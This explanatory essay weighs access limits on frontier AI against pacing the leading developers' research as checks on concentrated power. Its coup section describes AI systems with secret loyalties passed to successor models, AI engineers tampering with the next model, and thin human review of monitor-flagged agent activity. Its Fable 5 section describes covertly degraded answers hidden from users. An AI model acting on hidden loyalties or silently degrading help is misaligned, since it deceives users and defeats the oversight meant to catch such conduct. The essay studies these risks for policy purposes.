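# Restricting Access to Advanced AI or Slowing Its Leading Developers: Two Ways to Limit the Concentration of Power

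## The two kinds of limit and the problem they address

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its best public model, with safeguards that limited outsiders' use of it to build their own frontier models. A backlash began within hours, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). One critic, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, wrote that if a company with the top model wants to slow AI's self-improvement, it should bar itself from using that model for frontier research and let everyone else have it (Howard, 2026).

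The two positions favor different limits on advanced AI. One would restrict what others may do with the most capable models, and the other would slow research at the companies that build them. Both are proposed as ways to limit the concentration of power, in which a few people, firms or governments can act without needing others' consent or fearing their resistance. This worry is old, but AI gives it a new form because the best models now help build better ones, so whoever holds them can pull further ahead.

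### From training run to release

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability anyone has reached. A leading developer is a company whose best model is at or near that level, whether or not the public can use it.

Developers build such a model in overlapping stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet, then run pretraining, in which the model learns to predict that data. Pretraining takes a great deal of computing power ("compute") and sets most of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves as its makers want. Developers already use older models in this work. The training mix for Fable 5, for example, included synthetic data that other models had generated, according to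 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Someone also has to work out how to train the model. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides that work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training run. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

Developers keep a new model in-house before releasing it to the public. Staff spent months testing and refining the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini before their release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). They also used the systems in their own work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment, which means making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Some internal uses are routine, but the ones that matter here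 shape the developer's own research and infrastructure: writing machine-learning code, generating training data, evaluating models and doing safety research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls these "privileged tasks".

Most leading developers release a model by keeping its weights, the trained parameters, on their own servers and letting customers send requests. This lets a developer control who can use a model and with what safeguards. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, share the same weights. Anthropic offered Fable to everyone with extra safeguards and gave Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot control access in this way or take the model back.

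### Why use for AI research matters most

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Unlike a model that makes accounting cheaper, a model used this way improves the next model, which then helps AI researchers more. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release because what a company does with its models in private determines what the public will get later, and when.

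Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. But in its June system card, the company judged that Mythos 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers, especially senior ones, and found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. In July, however, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to prepare for slowing automated AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the letter as claiming, among other things, that the companies were close to fully automating this research. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because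 AI was helping to build AI.

Amodei called this recursive self-improvement, a term people use in a strict and a loose sense. In June, Anthropic reserved it for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and added that "we are not there yet". Amodei applied it to something already under way across the industry. The looser sense is more helpful for thinking about policy. In that sense, recursive self-improvement is the loop in which each AI model does much of the work of building a more capable successor, and *full* recursive self-improvement is the extreme at which the loop no longer needs people.

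The loop can matter well short of that extreme. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never becomes good at judging which problems are worth pursuing, researchers who set the direction and leave the rest to the model will each steer far more work than before. But speeding up one part of a process moves the bottleneck to another. At Anthropic, human code review soon became a bottleneck as the amount of new code grew. How much such bottlenecks slow the loop is unsettled, and it matters because a loop slowed by them gives the leading company a smaller advantage.

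### The internal-public gap

The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the models a developer uses itself and those the public can use. Part of the gap comes from delay. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and, as AI Frontiers noted, the public would wait months for it. Restrictions also contribute to the gap. Fable 5 users get Anthropic's newest weights for ordinary work, but in Anthropic's apps, requests that trigger a safeguard go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The gap can therefore be close to zero on some tasks and considerable on others.

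A delay between building a model and releasing it leaves time for safety tests. AI Frontiers also suggests lending unreleased models to cybersecurity firms so that they can patch weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. But the better a model becomes at research, the less reason its developer has to sell it, since every sale could speed up a rival. Stix and colleagues expect companies to cut back outside release for this reason, and think some of the most capable systems may only ever be used inside the companies that built them.

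One proposal in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) would reverse the gap by letting companies use only older models for AI research. The public would then have each new model before the company's own researchers could use it for this research, which the group calls a "negative internal-public gap".

Outsiders mostly have to guess at the size of the gap. In principle, they could measure it in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, but only if someone were allowed to test the internal models. Companies have no standard way of reporting on those models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* also notes that where the law exempts "research" and regulates "deployment", a system in daily operational use inside a company may count as research.

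### Three kinds of concentration

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an extreme case in which almost all global power ends up with a single country, a single company or even one person. These outcomes would come about in different ways, so a remedy for one may do nothing to prevent another.

**One developer over its rivals.** AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. The company already in the lead gains most from automating their work, which is why Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic. Rivals limit a company's power because customers can switch to them and governments can buy from them, but a large enough lead removes that check.

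**A few people within a developer.** Even if AI companies are evenly matched, a few people inside each one could control its models. Today, an executive who wanted to seize power would need many employees to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or call a journalist. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, examines what happens when AI systems do those employees' work instead. The heads of an AI project might build systems that are secretly loyal to them, or keep exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking.

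A government can gain power over everyone else through the AI it runs and through its control over the companies that make AI. The usual examples of government-run AI are surveillance and automated administration, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that democracies too have increased their spending on AI surveillance. Forethought's report adds that leaders who can replace soldiers and officials with loyal machines no longer need those people's support. As an example of control over companies, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that within days of Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from the model, and that Anthropic complied by suspending it for every customer.

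A policy can reduce one kind of concentration of power and worsen another. If a government can approve or refuse each large training run, the leading company loses some of its freedom, but officials can use that power against any company they dislike. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk in the scheme it prefers, in which assessors judge how dangerous each company's work is. Assessors could act out of malice, whereas a fixed rule on the use of computing power applies to all frontier companies alike. Restricting the best models to a few vetted users may keep a dangerous capability from a hostile state while strengthening the developer that does the vetting. A policy can also reduce two kinds of concentration at once. If a company may not use its newest model for research, it loses some of its lead, and its executives lose a private tool.

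Concentration is not catastrophic by definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts disaster from concentrated AI still has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Wide availability is not necessarily safe either, because it is unclear whether anyone can monitor and govern powerful capabilities once many people hold them.

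### What each measure acts on

The proposals differ in whose conduct they change. They can't be sorted by purpose, because Anthropic defended its restriction on outsiders partly as a way to avoid speeding up AI development overall, and people who want to restrain the leading companies give much the same reason.

An access limit restricts outsiders, such as rival companies, academic researchers, the public and foreigners, but not the developer's own staff. The developer may withhold a model entirely, offer it only to approved partners, or block particular uses. Access limits often target distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy part of its ability.

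A research limit acts on the leading developers themselves. The AI Futures Project sorts such measures by the thing they regulate, and the main forms are these:

- A *research-use cap* allows only models below a set age, rank or capability level to do AI research. The group's own example is a minimum age of nine months, counted from the end of training.
- A *compute floor* reserves a minimum share of a developer's computing power for a stated purpose, such as serving customers or safety research, and so leaves less for building the next model.
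- A *pause* stops the improvement of frontier models for a time, including models the public has never seen.
- A *risk limit* lets research continue for as long as outside assessors put the danger below some threshold.

Pacing is the general term for deliberately slowing the rise of frontier capability, without necessarily stopping it. Amodei says explicitly that the term does not mean halting training, and calls a halt infeasible and undesirable in a sequel two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Others, including the AI Futures Project, would start with a pause as a stopgap.

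A company or the state can set either kind of limit. Anthropic chose its safeguards on Fable 5, while the government imposed the order against foreign users. A company might adopt research limits alone, agree on them with its competitors or accept them under law. Most versions need somebody to check compliance, and a favourite candidate is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. The choice of who sets and checks a limit can affect the concentration of power as much as the limit itself.

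Instead of limiting access, a developer can widen it by offering its best model to everyone, sharing it with several independent institutions, publishing its research or releasing the model's weights. All of these speed up capability diffusion, the spread of an AI capability from the developer that first has it to rivals, researchers and the public. Wider access brings others closer to the leader without holding the leader back. For that reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders to protect against coups.

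In practice, the categories mix. Reserving a minimum amount of computing power for outside customers leaves less for research and gives others more access to the model. Howard's rule combines a research limit on the top company with open access for the rest, although Howard would prefer no slowdown at all and wants self-improving AI opened up "as much as possible".

### Safety as the usual argument

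Most supporters of either limit argue for it on safety grounds. According to Anthropic, the worry behind the Fable 5 restriction was that other developers would build equally dangerous systems without matching safeguards. The main argument for research limits is that people could lose control of models that improve faster than people can understand them, and that more time would help. The AI Futures Project says its proposals focus on minimising existential risk. It also lists other reasons for pacing, such as preventing misuse and softening job losses, but the concentration of power is not among them.

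Some people are mainly concerned with the concentration of power. Davidson and colleagues write almost entirely about it. Stix and colleagues name loss of control and the undetected accumulation of power as the two dangers of internal deployment. Howard complained that Anthropic's policy would increase a "power imbalance".

Critics also doubt that safety is the whole motive. Anthropic first applied its restriction in a hidden form. Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told followers in June that this lent weight to the theory that AI safety is hype in the service of monopoly. Karpf (2026) raised a similar objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Amodei called for a slowdown while heading the company that was winning the race.

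The motive behind a safety measure does not determine whether it entrenches a leader. Slowing the leading companies need not shrink their lead, because if they all slow by the same amount, the one in front can stay there. Amodei's own plan for coordinated pacing is meant to buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

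## How a private lead becomes power, and how each limit changes the lead

A lead in AI becomes power only when someone uses the better model for something that others can neither match nor stop. Otherwise, a company can top every benchmark and still have no power over anyone, because its customers can leave, its rivals may match it within weeks, and its staff can refuse orders. The most immediate use that can turn a lead into power is building the next model.

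### A research loop that rivals cannot join

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, gives recent figures on "handoff", the gradual transfer of research work, and then of decisions about it, from people to AI agents. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work that month, up from under 1% in February. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

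Evaluations by METR, a group that tests AI models, are a better guide to speed than counts of agents. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, and thought internal AI systems were probably part of the reason.

The last human steps matter a great deal because they limit the speed of the whole process, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does its share of a project instantly. Automating half the work then doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times faster, and automating 95% makes it twenty times faster. So near the end, a company that has automated slightly more than its rival could be working twice as fast. Real projects also wait for experiments to run, so these exact multiples are unlikely. But people already slow the process.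 Anthropic reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies into handing the remaining steps to AI too.

Stix and colleagues give a rough estimate of the resulting advantage. They assume that better algorithms normally let developers reach the same performance each year with a third of the computing power needed the year before. They then suppose that an internal AI system raises this yearly efficiency gain from threefold to ninefold. Because nine is three squared, a year of progress at the old pace would take six months. (They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but by this measure the rate doubles.) A rival that started level but had no such system would need three times as much computing power as the leader for the same performance after one year, and nine times as much after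 two. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes a more general remark Amodei made that year, that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

This depends on the rival lacking an equally good model. Rivals often lack one for a few months, because companies use new models in-house before releasing them. We can only guess whether companies will go further and never release their best research models, but some researchers are well placed to guess. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.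 Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would publicly deploy models that meaningfully speed up AI research, ten said no, four said yes and six thought it would depend on things like company culture and government intervention. These numbers shouldn't be read as a poll of the field, because the interviewers invited 182 people and sought out some of them for having written about self-improving AI.

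People in 12 of the interviews mentioned the danger of speeding up competitors as a reason to hold a model back, and people in ten mentioned scarce computing power. A chip used to serve customers isn't running experiments, and one researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. People in ten interviews mentioned revenue as a reason to release a model. A startup founder argued that holding one back is expensive because the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and investors want to see revenue growth. A PhD student described a way for a company to earn revenue and keep its private lead, which is to train a large model, never release it, and use it to produce cheaper models for sale.

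### Products built with models nobody else can buy

A private model is also useful outside AI research. *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, an essay in the newsletter Big Technology, examines when a company would profit from keeping a model private. If one or two companies have a long lead, they do best by selling their models at a high markup. If several companies have equally good models, the price of access falls, and the profit goes to whoever builds the best products on top. The essay places OpenAI and Anthropic between these extremes, with a narrow lead. Their best move may then be to stop selling their top models and use them to build software that competitors, who have only the previous generation, cannot build.

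Today, a firm that makes accounting software can rent the same model that an AI company would use to compete with it. If it lost that access, it would have to compete against its former supplier with worse tools. Stix and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a few companies have AI workforces that could "outcompete any human-based enterprise in virtually any sector". Some internal uses of AI would never be for sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that a company could give its best system full access to records of user behavior and have it work out what keeps users engaged.

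But the newsletter concedes that withholding a model would probably wipe out the fees that outside developers pay for access, just as both companies prepare to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disavowed the idea, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands". Withholding a model would also weaken the lead itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which computing power produces better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more computing power. A company that stops selling its best model breaks that cycle, and can afford to do so only if its own products earn more than the model did or its investors are very patient. Outright withdrawal is therefore less likely than milder versions, such as a later release, a weaker public model, or terms that keep competitors out.

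### Coups that need fewer people

A company with economic power is still subject to the law. In their April 2025 report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask how someone might use AI to escape the law by seizing control of a state.

Coups today depend on other people's cooperation, even when the plotters have guns. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on the book *Seizing Power* by Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side and avoid a bloodbath, so the plotters' main task is to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. Plotters capture a radio station and announce that the generals are with them, and soldiers believe it when they see no open resistance. A small part of the army can be enough to do this, but the new rulers still need people to run the country afterwards. Davidson mentions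 a junta in Ghana that eventually handed power back because discontent was so widespread. A head of state who dismantles the checks on the office from within, as happened in Venezuela, needs even more helpers and has to keep giving them reasons to help.

The Forethought report identifies three ways in which advanced AI could remove that need.

Leaders could replace soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey them personally. Davidson and colleagues worry that ordinary pressures could lead to this, though they don't expect AI to be slavishly obedient by default. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry during an international crisis. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. In another, managers at an AI company reject extra ethical limits on their AI engineers because the limits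 would hurt productivity. The AI engineers will then carry out any order that isn't illegal, which may include tampering with the next model.

**Secret loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. In 2025 this was hard to arrange secretly because it took many people and a lot of technical work. A chief executive with a private AI research workforce could have the AI do that work. Each generation of AI could then build the same loyalty into the next, and an army could eventually buy one of these systems. Davidson suggests in the interview that controlling 10% of military systems this way could be enough to seize power, provided the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

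A few people might have **exclusive access** to AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. This could be dangerous even in a country whose army and civil service have barely adopted AI, since the group could use it to plan a campaign, find weaknesses in opponents' computers or design weapons in secret. Davidson stresses that much of the benefit comes from denying opponents similar AI. A president trying to sideline the courts gains less from a brilliant AI adviser if the judges and the opposition have one too.

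Shrinking the gap between companies helps a lot against exclusive access, somewhat against secret loyalties and hardly at all against an openly loyal workforce. Exclusive access depends entirely on a lead over rivals. A lead also makes secret loyalties harder to find, because auditors would be using weaker AI than the AI that hid them. Companies at similar levels could use their systems to check one another's. An openly loyal workforce doesn't require a lead, because a government could build one with AI that several companies sell. The defence against it is a rule about whose orders the machines may follow.

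The dangers also reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access to a superb AI strategist can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and loyal AI engineers can build secret loyalties into other systems without question. Safety restrictions can add to the problem. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to keep the most dangerous abilities from the public, and perhaps from most employees, while chief executives and heads of state demand unrestricted access for themselves. They therefore want even these abilities shared with auditors, government safety institutes and legislators.

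### Growth that outsiders cannot see

Rivals and governments can respond to a growing lead only if they know about it, and Stix and colleagues argue that they might not. Until now, large advances in AI have needed large amounts of new hardware, and outsiders can see companies building data centres and buying chips. If AI systems speed up progress mainly by finding better algorithms, a company could improve its models enormously using computers it already has. Users would notice what a public model can do, but outsiders may see no sign of progress in a model that the company uses only internally.

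Stix and colleagues also think that such growth could escape the usual constraints on companies, because regulators investigate at human speed and AI workers don't strike. A company could gain power without anyone planning a takeover, for example if a government came to rely on its AI for the most important strategic work and then found the company too risky to oppose. They also describe a deliberate version, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model, begin with harmless purposes and drift into using it for their own ends.

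Employees are the people most likely to catch this, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automation could leave control of AI development in fewer hands. People already review little of the work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that staff read about 50 of them, which is about 0.0001% of all agent activity, or less. The monitors look for misbehaving AI, not dishonest executives, but misconduct by either is easier to hide in work that nobody reads.

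Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected insiders to leak milestones, and others mentioned the industry's habit of boasting. Both limit secrecy as long as companies have many human researchers who know what the best model can do.

### Whether a lead lasts, and whether it is enough

The record so far suggests that leads in AI are short. GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. By the time of that report, the lead had since changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The company in second place is usually close. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second at its release in November 2026, behind Anthropic's Claude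 Fable 5.2, with Google's best model just below. Even open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

This is good evidence that no company had pulled decisively ahead in public, but weaker evidence about private leads, because those rankings cover only models that outsiders could test. The frequent changes also partly reflect release dates. Two equally strong companies that release models in alternate months will swap first place with each release, whatever models each has in-house.

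The pattern may not survive a period in which AI does most of the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the chance at about 60% that such a period would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. At that speed, being four months behind would mean missing at least a year of progress at the old rate. Academics interviewed by Field and colleagues were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might hold everyone back. If the sceptics are right, the history of seven-week leads is a fair guide to the future, but the acceleration Forethought describes would soon make it out of date.

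A separate objection is that a capable model does not control anything by itself. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that all three of their dangers require AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, and that the two kinds of loyalty also require governments and armies to put AI in positions of trust. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, but they cannot yet replace the people whose refusal stops a coup. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that topped Epoch AI's capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

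States also have police and courts, and they can seize a data centre. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that if a company kept such a system to itself, the government would step in and "the FBI would raid them". That may well be true, and a raid would end the company's private lead. It would also give the model to the government, which according to Davidson is one of the likelier places for a coup to start.

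A company doesn't need superhuman AI to gain lesser kinds of power. Davidson and colleagues note that a company with a large enough lead could buy up more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotage them. The first two are familiar business tactics that companies can use now. The coup scenarios justify preparing early, but these more ordinary advantages are the better reason to care about the size of the lead today.

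### Five limits on the same two companies

A limit's effect on the lead depends on whom it slows and by how much. The following example shows the differences using made-up numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones.

A leader is 10 capability points ahead of a follower. Without AI, each company's researchers would add 10 points a year. The leader's best model multiplies that figure by 2, and the follower's by 1.5. Their nine-month-old models multiply it by only 1.6 and 1.3, respectively. Each year, the gap changes by the difference between the two companies' gains.

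| Case | Leader's gain per year | Follower's gain per year | Change in gap per year | Change in gap by the time the leader has gained 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each uses its own best model | 20 | 15 | +5 | +5 |
| 2. Both use the leader's best model | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The leader uses its older model, the follower uses the leader's best | 16 | 20 | −4 | −5 |
| 4. Each uses its own older model | 16 | 13 | +3 | +3.75 |
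| 5. Each uses its own best model, at half speed | 10 | 7.5 | +2.5 | +5 |

Case 1 represents the private research loop. An effective ban on rivals' use of the leader's model would produce the same situation. AI speeds up the follower too, but the follower still falls further behind the leader every year.

In case 2, the leader lets its rival use its best model for research. Both then advance at the same speed, so the gap stays at 10 points. Open access alone stops the lead from growing but doesn't close it.

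Only case 3 closes the gap, after two and a half years. It resembles Howard's proposal, which Willison (2026) quotes in full. The rule changes who is ahead more than it slows AI down. In the example, the frontier still advances by 16 points a year because the leader can do research with its older model, although Howard wrote that under this rule "the frontier doesn't advance", by definition.

Case 4 applies the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule to both companies, each using its own models. The gap still grows, but by 3 points a year instead of 5. The rule reduces AI's contribution but not the human contribution. The leader was getting more from AI, so it slows by 4 points a year, while the follower slows by 2.

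Case 5 represents a limit, on computing power for example, that halves the speed of both. At each level of capability, the leader is as far ahead as it would have been without the limit. It takes two years instead of one to gain 20 points, and the gap still grows by 5 points in that time. Under the nine-month rule, the leader gains 20 points in 15 months, and the gap grows by 3.75. Case 5 looks slightly better when judged by the yearly change, with the gap growing by only 2.5 points, because the leader also makes less progress each year.

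Equal slowing can even lengthen the lead, if one measures it in time. In case 1, the follower needs 10 ÷ 15 of a year, or 8 months, to reach the level at which the leader stands today. In case 5 it needs 10 ÷ 7.5 years, or 16 months. (It won't have caught up in either case, because the leader will have moved on to 13.3 points above it.)

Reports on the AI race can easily miss this change. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 distinguishes two gaps. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the current best, and the backward-looking gap is the time since the best was where the follower is now. If the leader is 10 points ahead and has been gaining 20 points a year, the backward-looking gap is 6 months. It is still 6 months on the day the follower slows down, although the forward-looking gap has just doubled from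 8 months to 16.

The longer wait matters if today's leading model can do something dangerous. If it can break into most computer systems, for example, the leader would have that ability to itself for 16 months instead of 8. But courts, legislatures and auditors don't slow down along with the AI companies, so they get twice as long to respond before the next jump in capability. Whether the extra time is worth a longer monopoly depends largely on whether anyone outside the company is allowed to see what it is doing. To hold the gap steady without opening access to the leader's model, a regulator would have to slow only the leader, cutting its speed by a quarter, from 20 points a year to 15.

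### What the example omits

The example covers only the power of one developer over its rivals, and not that of a few people within each company.

It also treats the two companies as identical apart from their models, but they have different amounts of computing power. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates the amount for each developer. This difference could matter more than anything in the table. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete and concludes that growth in this length must be proportional to growth in computing power. The paper's model assumes that no runaway loop in software occurs, so it can't show that such a loop is impossible. But if the paper's model is roughly right, a company with far more chips would stay ahead in case 3 despite using an older AI model for research.

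Revenue complicates the cases in a similar way, because over several years it could offset part of each limit's effect on the gap. The leader in case 3 may not use its best model for research, but it can sell the model to the whole industry, including the follower, and spend the money on chips. A leader that keeps its model private, as in case 1, gives up that income.

Talent could have the opposite effect, because researchers like to work with the best tools and some might leave a company that can't use the ones it builds. Case 2 probably makes open access look more effective than it is, since outsiders may get less from a model than the people who built it and can adapt it to their own systems. Theft and distillation would help the follower in any case where it is behind, even without anyone's permission.

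The most doubtful simplification is that the multipliers never change. If better models are also better researchers, the leader's multiplier will rise faster than the follower's. If they reached 3 and 2, the gap in case 1 would grow by 10 points a year instead of 5. Faster progress would also leave a nine-month-old model much further out of date, so the rule in case 4 would slow research by more than the table shows. The AI Futures Project counts this in the rule's favour, because the rule imposes little burden if AI research speeds up only modestly and has its largest effect if it speeds up sharply.

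## Limiting what outsiders may do with the best models

In the two-company example, the gap grew fastest when the follower could not use the leader's model at all. Few real access limits go that far. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has four main ways to limit access, and it can combine them.

A developer can keep its best model in-house, give selected partners access after checking who they are and what they want it for (known as trusted access), or release the model to everyone and block some uses. Anthropic blocks uses with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request and stop the main model from answering if the subject is off limits. A weaker model may answer instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

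The last option is to restrict use by contract. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes Anthropic's consumer terms, which forbid customers to use Claude "to develop any products or services that compete with our Services". The clause also mentions training any machine-learning model, and the essay calls it "absurdly broad" because Anthropic could use it against almost any AI research. Such a term is hard to enforce, because so many AI researchers write code with Claude that Anthropic would struggle to tell which of them are building a competitor. Anthropic could sue afterwards, but the competitor would already have had Claude's help.

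### From internal use to public release

Anthropic used all four options in the first half of 2026. Early signs in training suggested that a model called Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that it was unlikely to damage the company's own systems. The company had never done such a check before. Staff got the first version on February 24.

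In tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release for this reason. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require that decision, so the company was free to release the model then or later.

On April 7, six weeks after the staff got access, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a group of large organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Many of them had already been using it for several weeks. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and Google, which competes with Anthropic at the frontier. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for everyone's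 use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and apparent distillation attempts, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity blocks, and the company promised a similar programme for selected biologists. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months before the release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

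A government order interrupted both releases on June 12. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the models returned on July 1. Since then, Anthropic has loosened some of the limits. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Fable 5 began blocking about 85% fewer biology requests, though it still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic kept Fable public and limited Mythos to vetted users for versions 5.1, in September, and 5.2, in November. In October it folded Glasswing into a Cyber Verification Program, where security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access.

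Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model for 15 weeks before the public did, about twice as long as the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index. The delay gave software companies time to fix thousands of flaws before attackers could use a model of this class to find them, which is a strong argument for it. But it also gave Anthropic 15 weeks of research with a model that its rivals could not use for the same purpose, and that research advantage was not necessary for fixing the flaws.

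### The safeguard that users could not see

The launch announcement for Fable 5 listed three kinds of blocked request. The 319-page system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, added a fourth, which Anthropic called frontier LLM (large language model) development. Its examples were building the systems that run pretraining, building the infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing specialised AI chips.

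Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development overall, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. It was particularly concerned that other developers would build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical block would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

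Fable 5 answered requests in this category, but Anthropic reduced the quality of its help without notifying the user. Requests about hacking went to Opus 4.8 instead, and the user was notified. The system card listed three possible methods for reducing quality: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the reduction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

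Hiding such a safeguard could plausibly improve security, because people trying to defeat it learn less from each attempt if they can't tell whether it has triggered. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* presents this as the best argument for secrecy, but asks why Anthropic didn't also hide its safeguards against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater. Secrecy also keeps users from reporting mistakes, since they can't see them, and a company could gradually widen the restriction without anyone noticing.

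The reaction was harsh, including from some people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman reported that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the loss of access "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, mocked the idea of a model that would help with Alzheimer's research until the work touched on AI. Others worried that safety research would trigger the safeguard too.

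Anthropic backed down within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company announced that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers using its API would get a reason for each refusal. It warned that the new classifiers might block more harmless requests at first. One reader of the essay on silent safeguards soon reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus did the work well enough, the reader said, that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

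The reversal ended the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed the change but wrote that dropping the whole category would have been much better. In an update to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert praised the quick correction but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

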